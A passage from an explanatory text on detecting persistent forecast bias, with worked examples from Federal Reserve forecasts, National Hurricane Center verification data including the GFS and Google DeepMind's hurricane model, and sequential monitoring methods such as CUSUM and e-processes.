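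In practice the company would also have to estimate the averages, the noise and the switching probabilities. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. Hamilton's *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (2016) shows that this can work well on a long record. US growth averaged 4.5% a year in the quarters that the National Bureau of Economic Research classified as expansions, and 95% of those quarters were followed by another quarter of expansion. A two-regime model that used only the growth figures gave very similar estimates.

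A short record contains too few regime switches to separate a stable bias from the regime's effect. If an expansion has a 95% chance of continuing each quarter, it lasts 20 quarters on average. A two-year record that begins in an expansion has about a 70% chance of containing no switch, in which case it would provide almost no information about the other regime.

The regimes themselves may not be real. Hamilton argues that different forces can take over in a downturn, rejecting the view that a recession is only a run of unusually bad shocks and that dividing history into recessions and expansions is arbitrary. A forecasting model's run of overpredictions may be ordinary correlated noise, and an analyst who fits a two-regime model to it will get two regimes even if there is only one.

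### How a flexible model can explain a bias away

Suppose the grid company has three seasons with average errors of 4, 5 and 6 points. A persistent bias of 5 with small regime effects fits these averages, and so does a bias of zero with regime effects of 4, 5 and 6. If the regime effects are unconstrained, there are four unknowns and only three averages, so the analyst can set the bias b to zero without worsening the fit. The hierarchical model avoids this by assuming that regime effects come from a distribution centered on zero. Three large effects in the same direction are then improbable, although less improbable if the analyst allows a large σ₀.

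A regime-switching model has no separate term for b. Each regime has its own average error, and the long-run bias is the average of these, weighted by the share of time spent in each regime. If the deployed model overpredicts by 5% throughout its first winter, an analyst could assign every day to an energy-saving regime and assume that the error in normal times is zero. That would leave no normal days in the record to test the assumption against.

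Adding regimes usually improves the fit, so a good fit is weak evidence that the regimes exist. Models with many regimes need strong assumptions to make up for the lack of data. Hamilton cites a model with ten regimes that relied on prior information, and another with thousands that restricted how parameters could differ between regimes.

Defining the regimes after looking at the errors is even riskier. Suppose an unbiased model's monthly average errors vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. After a year, an analyst labels the six months with the highest errors "high-price months." On average, the model will appear to overpredict by about 1.5 points in those months and underpredict by about 1.5 points in the other six. An ordinary t test that ignores how the analyst chose the groups would put them about four standard errors apart.

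The company can guard against this by defining its regimes from other data, such as wholesale prices, and fixing the definition before it examines the errors. If someone notices a pattern before the regimes are defined, the fair test is whether it appears in later data. Rossi points out that changes in forecasting performance are easier to detect in hindsight than at the end of the record, when forecasters most need to know about them.

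### Testing whether known conditions predict performance

If the company has a second model, it can test whether conditions known in advance predict which model will do better. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003) introduces a test for this. The test uses two sets of forecasts for the same outcomes, a loss function such as squared error, and one or more variables known when the forecasts were made. For the grid company, these variables could be a constant equal to 1 every day and an indicator for winter.

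The null hypothesis is that nothing known at the time of forecasting predicts the difference between the two losses. For each day, the analyst multiplies the loss difference by each variable. If Z is the list of average products, Ω their estimated variance matrix and n the number of forecasts, the statistic is

T = n Z′ Ω⁻¹ Z

With one variable, T is the square of the average product's distance from zero, measured in standard errors. The analyst compares T with a chi-square distribution, whose 5% threshold is 3.84 for one variable and 5.99 for two. Forecasts made several steps ahead have overlapping errors, so the estimate of Ω must allow for correlation.

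The test may miss patterns that the chosen variables don't capture, and irrelevant variables reduce its power. Giacomini and White suggest business-cycle indicators for economic forecasts, since one method may be better in booms and another in recessions.

The test compares accuracy, but the company can also use it to study bias by comparing the model with a corrected copy of itself. Suppose the copy lowers every forecast by 2 points. If the original error is e, the difference in squared error is

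e² − (e − 2)² = 4(e − 1)

The corrected copy is more accurate on average only if the true average error is above 1 point, half the correction. Adding a winter indicator to the same comparison tests whether the correction helps more in winter.

The threshold for T is an approximation that requires a long record. In simulations based on US consumer prices, Giacomini and White used 468 months of data and found slightly fewer false alarms than intended. In simulations with 368 months, or about thirty winters, a test at the 10% level detected a fairly weak correlation of 0.15 to 0.2 between successive loss differences more than half the time. With data from only one winter, the indicator would be the same every day, so the test could not distinguish winter from the rest of the year.

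Giacomini and White's test requires forecasters who keep re-estimating their models to use a limited window of recent data. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* shows that the test's null hypothesis cannot be true when that window has a fixed length and moves forward. The null hypothesis can also be false for many common kinds of data even when there are no parameters to estimate. The company learns little about which model to use by rejecting a hypothesis that could not have been true.

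### Testing for changes over time

A company that can't say which conditions matter can look for periods in which one model does better. Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, call their method for this the fluctuation test. It needs two sets of forecasts, a loss function and a window length of m forecasts. The analyst moves the window through the record and at each position calculates

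F = (sum of the m loss differences) / (σ̂√m)

where σ̂ is an estimate of their standard deviation that allows for correlation over time. The null hypothesis is that the two models have the same expected loss at every date. The analyst rejects it if the largest value of F, ignoring its sign, exceeds a threshold.

Checking many windows makes a large value more likely to occur by chance, so the thresholds are higher than the usual 1.96. At the 5% level, the threshold is 3.39 if each window covers a tenth of the forecasts and 2.78 if it covers half. Short windows can reveal brief changes, but only if the changes are large.

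The test needs many observations both in each window and in the whole record. Giacomini and Rossi applied a version of it to 145 quarters of European data, with windows of 70 quarters. They compared how well a theory-based economic model and purely statistical models fitted the data. The theory-based model seemed to gain a clear advantage in the early 1990s, but the data preparation had removed a trend calculated from the entire record. When Giacomini and Rossi recalculated the trend within each window, the advantage disappeared.

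Changes in the size of the noise can also distort the test's false-alarm rate and reduce its power if ignored, according to *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility*. The paper proposes versions of the test that allow for these changes.

A significant fluctuation test shows that the models' performance differed in at least one period, but not whether the difference lasted. Giacomini and Rossi offer a second test, for a single change at an unknown date, that helps determine this. One part of its statistic measures the average difference over the whole record, and the other measures how much the difference changed at the most likely date. If only the first part is significant, the evidence favors the view that one model was better throughout. If only the second is significant, performance changed and neither model was consistently better. If both are significant, the test can't identify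 a single cause. The test also doesn't look for changes in the first and last 15% of the record, so it would miss a recent one.

Forecasters can also use moving windows to look for bias in a single model. Rossi examined the Federal Reserve's forecasts of US inflation two quarters ahead, which were too low in the 1970s and too high for about two decades after 1980. A standard test over the whole period found no evidence of bias, with a p-value of 0.81, because the errors cancelled out. A test that repeated the calculation in moving windows rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased and efficient throughout. Still, two long episodes of opposite bias are weak evidence of how the forecasts would err in the next one.

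### The Federal Reserve and recessions

Errors can also cancel between recessions and expansions. Sinclair, Joutz and Stekler (2009), in *Can the Fed Predict the State of the Economy?*, studied forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff from the last quarter of 1965 to the last quarter of 2003. For each variable, they related the actual figure to the forecast and to an indicator of the economy's state. For growth one quarter ahead, in annualized percent, the result was

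actual growth = 1.92 + 0.55 × forecast − 3.74 × recession

where the last variable is 1 in a recession and 0 otherwise. The coefficients are not average errors, because the error also depends on the forecast. When the staff predicted 3% growth, the equation implies actual growth of about 3.6% in an expansion and −0.2% in a recession. The forecast was too low by 0.6 points in the first case and too high by 3.2 in the second. These errors would cancel if the economy were in recession 15% of the time.

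The next table gives the coefficient on the economy's state for all three variables in the study. For inflation, the indicator is 1 when inflation is rising.

| Variable | State | Current quarter | One quarter ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Recession | −0.44 | −3.74 |
| Inflation | Rising inflation | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Unemployment | Recession | 0.02 | 0.19 |

All three coefficients were significant for forecasts one quarter ahead, but none was significant for forecasts of the current quarter. Once a recession had begun, the staff lowered their growth forecasts for that quarter by about 1.6 points on average. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that the staff knew the current state of the economy but could not predict the next quarter's. They also tested whether the staff had deliberately leaned toward the less harmful kind of mistake, but this did not explain the one-quarter-ahead result.

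The sample covers 153 quarters but only six recessions, as dated by the NBER, so the estimate for growth is an average over just six episodes. In *Time-dependent Bias in the Fed's Greenbook Forecasts*, Ericsson, Hood and colleagues returned to the question with a method that searches for unusual observations without using recession dates. They too found large biases that varied with the business cycle and that standard tests typically missed.

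Even so, an ideal forecaster would make similar errors. Suppose growth averages 4% in expansions and −1% in recessions, and nobody can improve on an estimated 15% chance of a recession next quarter. The best forecast is 3.25%, which will be 0.75 points too low if the expansion continues and 4.25 points too high if a recession begins. As with Tichy's supermarket forecasts, grouping errors by something that became known only later makes a sound forecast look biased.

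The Federal Reserve's staff could not have corrected their forecasts for recession errors, because they did not know in advance when a recession would occur. The grid company has the same problem with energy-saving campaigns. It can correct a winter bias in advance because it knows when winter starts, but it can correct for a campaign only if it can recognize one when it issues the forecast.

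## What do hurricane forecast records show?

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) checks its forecasts against what each storm did and publishes the errors after every season. Its records cover many storms in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, so analysts can see whether an average error recurs under different conditions. In the error model used so far, forecast errors from the same season or the same storm can share an effect, r.

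### How the center measures errors and skill

Every six hours, the center's forecasters predict the position and maximum wind speed of each tropical cyclone at eight lead times from 12 to 120 hours. After the season, they compare these predictions with the "best track", a smoothed reconstruction of the storm's history. They count a forecast only if the storm was a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when they issued the forecast and at the time being forecast.

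Track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, in nautical miles (about 1.15 miles each). Intensity error is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual wind speeds, in knots. To measure bias, the center keeps the sign of intensity errors and the compass direction of track errors, so that a miss to the east offsets a miss to the west.

Some storms are harder to predict than others, so the center also calculates a skill score. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, define it as

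skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The National Hurricane Center compares its track forecasts with those of a simple model called CLIPER5. This model uses the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms, but no information about the current state of the atmosphere, so the center treats its accuracy as "no skill". A similar model, Decay-SHIFOR5, is the baseline for intensity forecasts. In the Atlantic in 2025, official track forecasts two days ahead missed by 53.4 nautical miles on average, and CLIPER5 missed by 190.6. The official error was 72% smaller, which is a skill of 72%.

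The baseline helps separate bad forecasts from difficult storms. Official five-day intensity errors in the Atlantic averaged 20.4 knots in 2025, 50% above the 2020–24 mean of 13.6. The baseline's error rose by 90%, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, so the skill of the official forecasts rose from 32% to 46% even though their errors grew. The storms were harder to predict in 2025, when three reached Category 5, the highest category, and about 10% of the season's forecasts involved rapid strengthening.

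Critics have argued that these baselines measure difficulty poorly. In an unpublished study of 1990–2009, the center found that the track baseline's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors one day ahead, but only 23% five days ahead. The intensity baseline's errors explained 50 to 69% of the variance in official intensity errors at every lead time. Cangialosi and colleagues conclude that the baselines are suitable for a season or longer but probably less useful for smaller samples, such as a single storm.

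Hurricane Kristy, an eastern Pacific storm, shows how a small sample can distort a skill score. *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) lists an error of 8.6 knots for official intensity forecasts four days ahead and 21.6 knots for the simple baseline model, which gives a skill of 60%. Five days ahead, there were only three forecasts, with an official error of 16.7 knots and a baseline error of 1.3 knots. The skill score was therefore about −1,200%, mostly because the baseline happened to be very accurate in those three cases.

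### Two biases that changed from year to year

Skill scores don't measure the direction of errors, so they can't show whether a bias persists. An analyst has to compare average signed errors over several years to tell.

In 2025 the National Hurricane Center's five-day Atlantic track forecasts had a bias of 120 nautical miles toward the east-northeast. The average miss in any direction was 162 nautical miles, so most of the error was in the same direction. Over 2020–24 the bias was in nearly the same direction but only 11 nautical miles. By contrast, five-day eastern Pacific intensity forecasts were too low by nearly the same amount in both periods, averaging 5.7 knots in 2025 and 5.6 knots over 2020–24.

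These pooled averages can hide years with opposite biases. The two verification reports give averages for 2019–23, 2020–24 and 2024 alone, and the number of forecasts in each. Multiplying each average by its number of forecasts gives a total for each period, and subtracting these totals from one another gives approximate figures for 2019 and for 2020–23.

| Period | Atlantic track bias, five days ahead | Eastern Pacific intensity bias, five days ahead |
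|---|---|---|
| 2019 (calculated) | About 80 nautical miles southwest (78 forecasts) | About +11 knots (61 forecasts) |
| 2020–23 (calculated) | About 20 nautical miles northeast (452) | About −4 knots (206) |
| 2024 | 62 nautical miles south-southwest (79) | −17.3 knots (31) |
| 2025 | 120 nautical miles east-northeast (64) | −5.7 knots (67) |

The calculated figures assume that the data did not change between reports. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* (2025), figures in the yearly reports can differ from those published later because the center has changed its procedures and revised some best tracks.

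The Atlantic track bias behaves like regime-dependent noise. It pointed southwest in 2019, south-southwest in 2024 and east-northeast in 2025. The average bias for 2020–24 is small partly because opposite errors cancelled. If the center had moved its 2025 forecasts north to offset the 2024 bias, it would have made them worse.

The eastern Pacific intensity bias was also less stable than the two matching averages suggest. It was strongly positive in 2019 and strongly negative in 2024. The 2024 season accounted for 13% of the five-day forecasts for 2020–24 but 40% of the net underprediction. Most of the 2024 underprediction came from Hurricane Gilma, which twice strengthened rapidly and by more than forecasters expected. The forecasts were too low in three of the table's four periods, so a modest persistent bias is possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

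Forecasters make the official forecasts by combining many computer models with their own judgment, and both change over time. In 2025 the center used AI weather models in its live forecasts for the first time, so the figures for 2019 and 2025 come from somewhat different systems.

### Storms that strengthen rapidly

Rapid intensification is a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum winds within 24 hours. For Atlantic storms that intensified this quickly, Cangialosi and Martinez found that official intensity forecasts were 26 knots too low on average in 2010–14 and 16 knots too low in 2020–24. The bias has kept the same sign for over a decade but has shrunk. They attribute the decrease to better models and scientific understanding.

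Forecasters may not be able to correct the remaining 16-knot error, because the analysis selects storms by what they later did. This selection makes even an ideal forecast look too low, as with the supermarket goods that sold well.

The errors for all storms fit this explanation. Over 2020–24, the average intensity bias in the Atlantic was at most half a knot at every lead time up to four days. Forecasts for storms that did not intensify rapidly must therefore have been slightly too high, so raising every forecast by 16 knots would make most of them worse.

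A fairer test also counts the times when forecasters predicted rapid intensification and it did not happen. The center uses the critical success index for this:

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

A forecaster who predicted rapid intensification for every storm would miss no episodes but give many false alarms, and so would score low on the index. For Atlantic storms that intensified rapidly in 2023–25, Cangialosi and colleagues report that the official forecasts detected more episodes than the computer models did and scored higher on the index. So the decline from 26 to 16 knots probably reflects real improvement, though the remaining 16 knots are hard to interpret.

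An AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a more clearly correctable bias. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model greatly underestimated storm intensity in 2025 and did worse than a simple climatology. In August 2026 its developers added a simple correction, which cut the intensity error to about a third of its original size when they applied it to the 2025 season. A simple correction could remove that much error only if most of the error was systematic.

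### How many storms are behind an average?

The center's long-range averages come from far fewer storms than forecasts. A five-day forecast counts only if the storm still exists five days later, so short-lived storms add none. A storm that lasts longer adds another forecast every six hours. In 2024, Hurricane Beryl accounted for 23 of the Atlantic's 79 five-day forecasts and Hurricane Leslie for 20.

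| Five-day forecasts in 2024 | Forecasts | Storms | Largest contributor | Forecasts with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | 79 | 8 | Beryl, 23 | 9 |
| Eastern Pacific | 31 | 3 | Gilma, 26 | 4 |

Two five-day forecasts issued six hours apart share 114 of their 120 hours. If one forecast gets the winds steering a storm wrong, the model's next forecast will probably have a similar error. This is called serial correlation. The last column of the table shows how many forecasts would remain if an analyst kept only those issued at least five days apart for each storm, which would leave two of Gilma's 26.

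Thinning the data this way is simple but discards information, since forecasts a day or two apart may not be fully redundant. An analyst can instead keep every forecast and reduce the effective sample size, or can average or resample the errors by storm, as the grid company did by season. The center's yearly reports give averages and the number of forecasts, but no significance tests or adjustments for serial correlation.

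Averaging by storm can change the conclusion. In the Atlantic in 2024, official five-day track forecasts were more accurate than the baseline for all eight storms. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of either one winning all eight would be 0.8%. Over the same 79 forecasts, the official intensity forecasts had a skill of 33%, but they beat the baseline in only four of the eight storms. The t statistic for the eight differences is 1.96, below the 2.36 needed for significance at the 5% level. One season was enough to demonstrate skill in five-day forecasts of track but not of intensity.

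Eight storms from one season may still not be independent, because they share that season's ocean temperatures and large-scale winds. Cangialosi and colleagues partly address this by comparing models only on forecasts that every model made. An unusually difficult storm then raises every model's error, and much of its effect cancels in the comparison. They also rank models over three seasons combined. Neither step helps if a storm is difficult for one model in particular.

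### The GFS model's bad year

The Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US global weather model, predicts the weather by solving physical equations. Each run finishes too late for the forecast the center is preparing, so forecasters use the previous run, adjusted to the storm's current position and strength. In 2024 the GFS was among the best individual models for Atlantic tracks four and five days ahead. In 2025 it had the largest five-day error of any model in the center's comparison.

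| Five-day track error (nautical miles) | Atlantic 2024 | Atlantic 2025 | Eastern Pacific 2024 | Eastern Pacific 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFS | 157.5 | 362.3 | 112.7 | 159.1 |
| Official forecast | 115.3 | 168.5 | 111.0 | 111.9 |
| European model | 164.1 | 174.5 | 147.9 | 136.1 |
| Canadian model | 177.4 | 179.9 | 182.0 | 213.4 |
| No-skill baseline | 388.5 | 428.8 | 284.6 | 403.7 |
| GFS skill | 59% | 16% | 60% | 61% |
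| Number of forecasts | 79 | 59 | 22 | 49 |

Storms that were harder to forecast can't explain the Atlantic result, because the baseline's error rose by only 10% while the GFS error more than doubled. The GFS was already less accurate at short range, with an average one-day error of 46 nautical miles, compared with 31 for the official forecasts.

The eastern Pacific figures are less clear. The GFS error rose by 41% there, but the baseline's error rose by almost the same proportion, so the model's skill hardly changed. But the GFS went from being more accurate than the European model in 2024 to less accurate in 2025. A flaw that affected every storm equally should have lowered GFS skill in both oceans. The records fit better with a problem specific to Atlantic conditions in 2025, though they don't rule out a smaller decline elsewhere.

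Hurricane Melissa contributed heavily to the Atlantic error. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that the GFS kept predicting that Melissa would turn out to sea, which it never did. The model's five-day forecasts for the storm missed by about 500 miles on average. Melissa probably doesn't account for the whole increase, however. If the GFS had matched its 2024 accuracy on every other storm, Melissa would have had to supply about 60% of the season's five-day forecasts to explain the increase, even if the 500-mile figure is in nautical miles. The largest share from any storm in 2024 was Beryl's 29%.

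Some people blamed government cuts that reduced the collection of weather data. Michael Lowry, Local 10's hurricane specialist, doubted this because missing data would presumably have harmed other physics-based global models too. The center's later figures support his objection. In the Atlantic, the European model's five-day error rose by 6% between 2024 and 2025, and the Canadian model's by 1%. The cause was still unclear when Lowry wrote in November 2025, and the center's March 2026 verification report does not identify one.

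The 2026 season has provided little evidence about whether the problem persisted. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports that the Atlantic had ten named storms but only one hurricane, Isaias, in a year with a very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the GFS ensemble, a set of runs with slightly different starting conditions, predicted landfall too far west and at least a day late.

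The physics-based European ensemble made the same mistakes, so Isaias is not good evidence of a flaw specific to the GFS. The GFS ensemble also differs from the single GFS run that did badly in 2025. The ensemble average had a five-day Atlantic error of 192 nautical miles that season, not much more than the error of the official forecasts. The center published its last two verification reports in March and April of the year after each season, so a full comparison for 2026 is probably still months away.

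### Google DeepMind's record

In June 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a hurricane model that learned from global weather data and 45 years of storm records instead of solving physical equations. In its first season, its track forecasts were often more accurate than the official ones, but the lead times at which it did best differed between the two oceans.

| Lead time | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official |
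|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 26.4 | 31.1 | 27.5 | 27.3 |
| 2 days | 41.4 | 49.2 | 38.7 | 41.1 |
| 3 days | 66.5 | 81.4 | 45.3 | 52.6 |
| 4 days | 111.7 | 113.9 | 56.7 | 77.8 |
| 5 days | 173.1 | 168.5 | 87.3 | 111.9 |

These are average track errors for 2025 in nautical miles. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's errors were 15 to 18% smaller one to three days ahead, but about 3% larger five days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the errors were about equal one day ahead, and DeepMind's were 27% smaller at four days and 22% smaller at five.

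The five-day figures come from only 59 Atlantic forecasts and 49 Pacific ones, so it would be risky to conclude that the model is better at short range in one ocean and at long range in the other. The comparison excludes the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because the model was not yet available. That leaves at most 11 named storms in the Atlantic, and fewer would have lasted long enough to provide a five-day forecast, as only eight of 18 did in 2024.

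DeepMind's intensity forecasts for the Atlantic were about as accurate as the official forecasts at most lead times but less accurate at 12 hours, with an average error of 7.1 knots compared with 6.1 for the official forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, its errors were larger than the official ones at every lead time, averaging 16.7 knots at five days compared with 14.2.

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) claims that the model can give an extra day of warning. The center's 2025 figures are consistent with this claim when DeepMind's model is compared with the European physics-based model. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's three-day track error of 66.5 nautical miles was close to the European model's two-day error of 65.2. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's three-day error of 45.3 was smaller than the European model's two-day error of 54.0. DeepMind's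 model did not have a full day's advantage over the official forecasts in either ocean.

The official forecasts are an imperfect baseline for judging DeepMind's model, because forecasters could see its predictions. Official errors usually rise when the GFS does badly, but in 2025 the official track forecasts were more accurate than their five-year average. Lowry thinks this was probably because forecasters gave less weight to the GFS and could consult DeepMind's model. If so, the model's measured advantage over the official forecasts would shrink as forecasters found it more useful.

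In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett, then the center's science officer, urged caution about individual successes. AI models predicted Melissa's track and strength early, but he noted that traditional models did better in other cases and that judging a new model takes a long time. Melissa is also a weak basis for choosing between DeepMind and the GFS because people remember the storm for how much the two models differed, so it probably overstates the usual gap between them.

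DeepMind's advantage on tracks continued in 2026. Local 10 reported that through September 6, DeepMind's five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts, while its intensity errors were about the same. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, compiled these preliminary figures, which combine storms from the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific.

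Most of the evidence about hurricanes in those figures must come from the Pacific. The first Atlantic hurricane of the season did not form until October (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*), while the eastern Pacific had 10 hurricanes over the whole season, eight of them major (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*). The September results suggest that DeepMind's long-range advantage in the Pacific returned, but they give little evidence about whether its five-day forecasts in the Atlantic were still less accurate than the official ones.

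DeepMind then did well on Isaias in the Atlantic. Three days ahead, it predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the actual location. In mid-October, Lowry reported that DeepMind was still more accurate than the official track forecasts across all storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. An advantage that appears in both an active Atlantic season and a strong El Niño year is less likely to depend on one kind of season. But Lowry also mentioned upgrades to the model since 2025, so part of the 2026 result may come from those upgrades rather than from a stable advantage of the original model.

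## How can errors be tested repeatedly without false alarms?

A grid company that loses money every day its model is wrong may want to check the model weekly, since yearly checks like the National Hurricane Center's would be too slow. Each check is another chance to mistake noise for a flaw. Sequential tests allow for this by limiting either the total probability of a false alarm or how often false alarms occur.

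### How weekly checks add up

If the company runs an ordinary 5% test each week on that week's data alone, the chance of at least one false alarm in n weeks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 64% after 20 weeks. Retesting all the data collected so far raises the chance of a false alarm less, because successive tests share most of their data. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the total false-alarm rates for that case.

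| Number of 5% tests | Each week's data alone | All data so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

With unlimited retesting, a false alarm is certain in both columns, yet repeated testing is common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

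Pocock limits false alarms by making each test stricter. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0158 when five tests are planned, or below 0.0075 when twenty are planned. In Pocock's example of a lymphoma trial, the fifth and last analysis gave a p-value between 0.0158 and 0.05, so the difference between the treatments was not significant. The analyst has to choose the number of tests in advance, which suits a clinical trial better than a model that may stay in use indefinitely.

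### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in the 1940s. The tester specifies two exact hypotheses and the acceptable probabilities of a false alarm (α) and a missed flaw (β). Suppose the company's weekly average errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The null hypothesis is an average error of zero, and the alternative is an average overprediction of 2 points.

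The test starts at 1. Each week, the company multiplies the running total by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that week's error is under the alternative than under the null hypothesis. For an error of x points, this is

exp(x/2 − 1/2)

An error of 5 points multiplies the total by 7.4, and an error of −3 multiplies it by 0.14. The company stops and signals a flaw if the total reaches (1 − β)/α. It stops and accepts the null hypothesis if the total falls to β/(1 − α). With α at 5% and β at 20%, these limits are 16 and 0.21. This guarantees that the two error rates will be approximately α and β, and no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

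That efficiency depends on choosing the right alternative. If the true bias is 1 point, halfway between the hypotheses, the total has no tendency to rise or fall. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* warns that such a test may never reach a decision. If the errors are independent, the test eventually stops, but it can take a long time. Accepting the null hypothesis also ends the monitoring, so the test can't detect a flaw that develops later.

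### Page's cumulative sum

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, looks for a change that could begin at any time. Its inputs are the baseline, the standard deviation of the errors, an allowance k and a limit h. The allowance is usually half the shift that the analyst wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. If z is the week's error in standard deviations from the baseline, the update is

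C = max(0, previous C + z − k)

The company raises an alarm when C exceeds h. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects underprediction. For a 2-point shift and a standard deviation of 2, k is 0.5, so each week adds z − 0.5, which is the logarithm of Wald's likelihood ratio. Unlike the sum in Wald's test, C never falls below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't offset the evidence of a later flaw.

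CUSUM's guarantee covers the average run length, which is the average number of observations before a signal. It does not limit the probability of ever giving a false alarm, and one is certain to happen eventually. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares a two-sided CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) with a simple rule that signals when a single observation is more than three standard deviations from the baseline.

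| True shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM | Three-standard-deviation rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

With weekly data, CUSUM would give a false alarm about every nine years. The rows with a true shift show the detection delay, the time from the start of a flaw to the signal. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, explain that, for a given run length, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay if the analyst knows the distribution of the errors before and after the change. The simple rule detects very large shifts slightly faster, so analysts often run both.

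### E-processes

An e-process measures evidence as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with 1 unit and chooses each bet before seeing the next error. If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy can make money on average. After each error, the company multiplies the current wealth by the payoff of the latest bet. It raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the significance level, so the threshold is 20 for a 5% test. Ville's inequality, proved in 1939, guarantees that if the null hypothesis is true, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

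Wald's likelihood ratio is one such payoff, so we can compare the three methods on a single stream of errors. In this invented example, the model is unbiased for five weeks and then starts to overpredict.

| Week | Error (points) | Likelihood ratio | CUSUM (limit 5) | E-process (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.65 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.08 |
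| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.72 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 4 | 4.48 | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 5 | 7.39 | 4.5 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 1.65 |
| 11 | 4 | 4.48 | 6.0 | 7.39 |
| 12 | 4 | 4.48 | 7.5 | 33.1 |

Wald's test stops in week 3, three weeks before the bias begins, and accepts the null hypothesis because the total, 0.08, is below the lower limit of 0.21. CUSUM signals in week 11. The e-process signals in week 12, after recovering from its decline in the good weeks.

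That handicap grows with time. Over 50 weeks without bias, the logarithm of the wealth would fall by about 25. If a bias of 2 points then began, it would raise the logarithm by an average of 0.5 a week, so the wealth would take about 56 weeks to reach 20, while CUSUM would still take about 10 weeks to give an alarm. This e-process is therefore better suited to a bias present since release than to one that begins later. Shin and colleagues address this by starting a new e-process at every observation and adding them together. Like CUSUM, the combined process guarantees an average run length instead of a 5% limit on the chance of ever giving a false alarm.

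An average run length can also hide early false alarms. A method that signals in week 1 half the time and in week 929 otherwise has an average run length of 465 weeks. Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that methods like that of Shin and colleagues avoid this problem. If their limit is b, the probability of a false alarm in the first t observations is at most t/b.

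Unlike Wald's test, an e-process never accepts the null hypothesis, and the company can stop or continue for any reason without losing the guarantee. The evidence can also weaken as more data arrive. Ramdas and colleagues point out that the highest wealth so far is not an e-process, so an analyst can't report a past peak of 15 as the current evidence. One divided by that peak, 0.067, is still a valid p-value. They also warn against staking all the wealth on one bet, because an e-process that falls to zero stays there.

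### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives a range of plausible values for the bias after every observation. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% probability of containing the true value at all times, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that probability only at one time chosen in advance. To build one, the analyst runs a separate e-process against each possible value of the bias and keeps the values whose e-process is below 20. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) gives a formula for the wealth that does not need bell-curve errors. After errors y₁ to yₙ, the wealth of the bet against a bias of m is

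(1 + λ₁(y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(yₙ − m))

where each λ is a stake chosen before its error arrives and kept small enough that no factor reaches zero.

If the errors do follow a bell curve, the analyst can spread the bet over many possible biases. One such method gives an interval of

average error ± σ√((n + ρ) ln((n + ρ)/(ρα²)))/n

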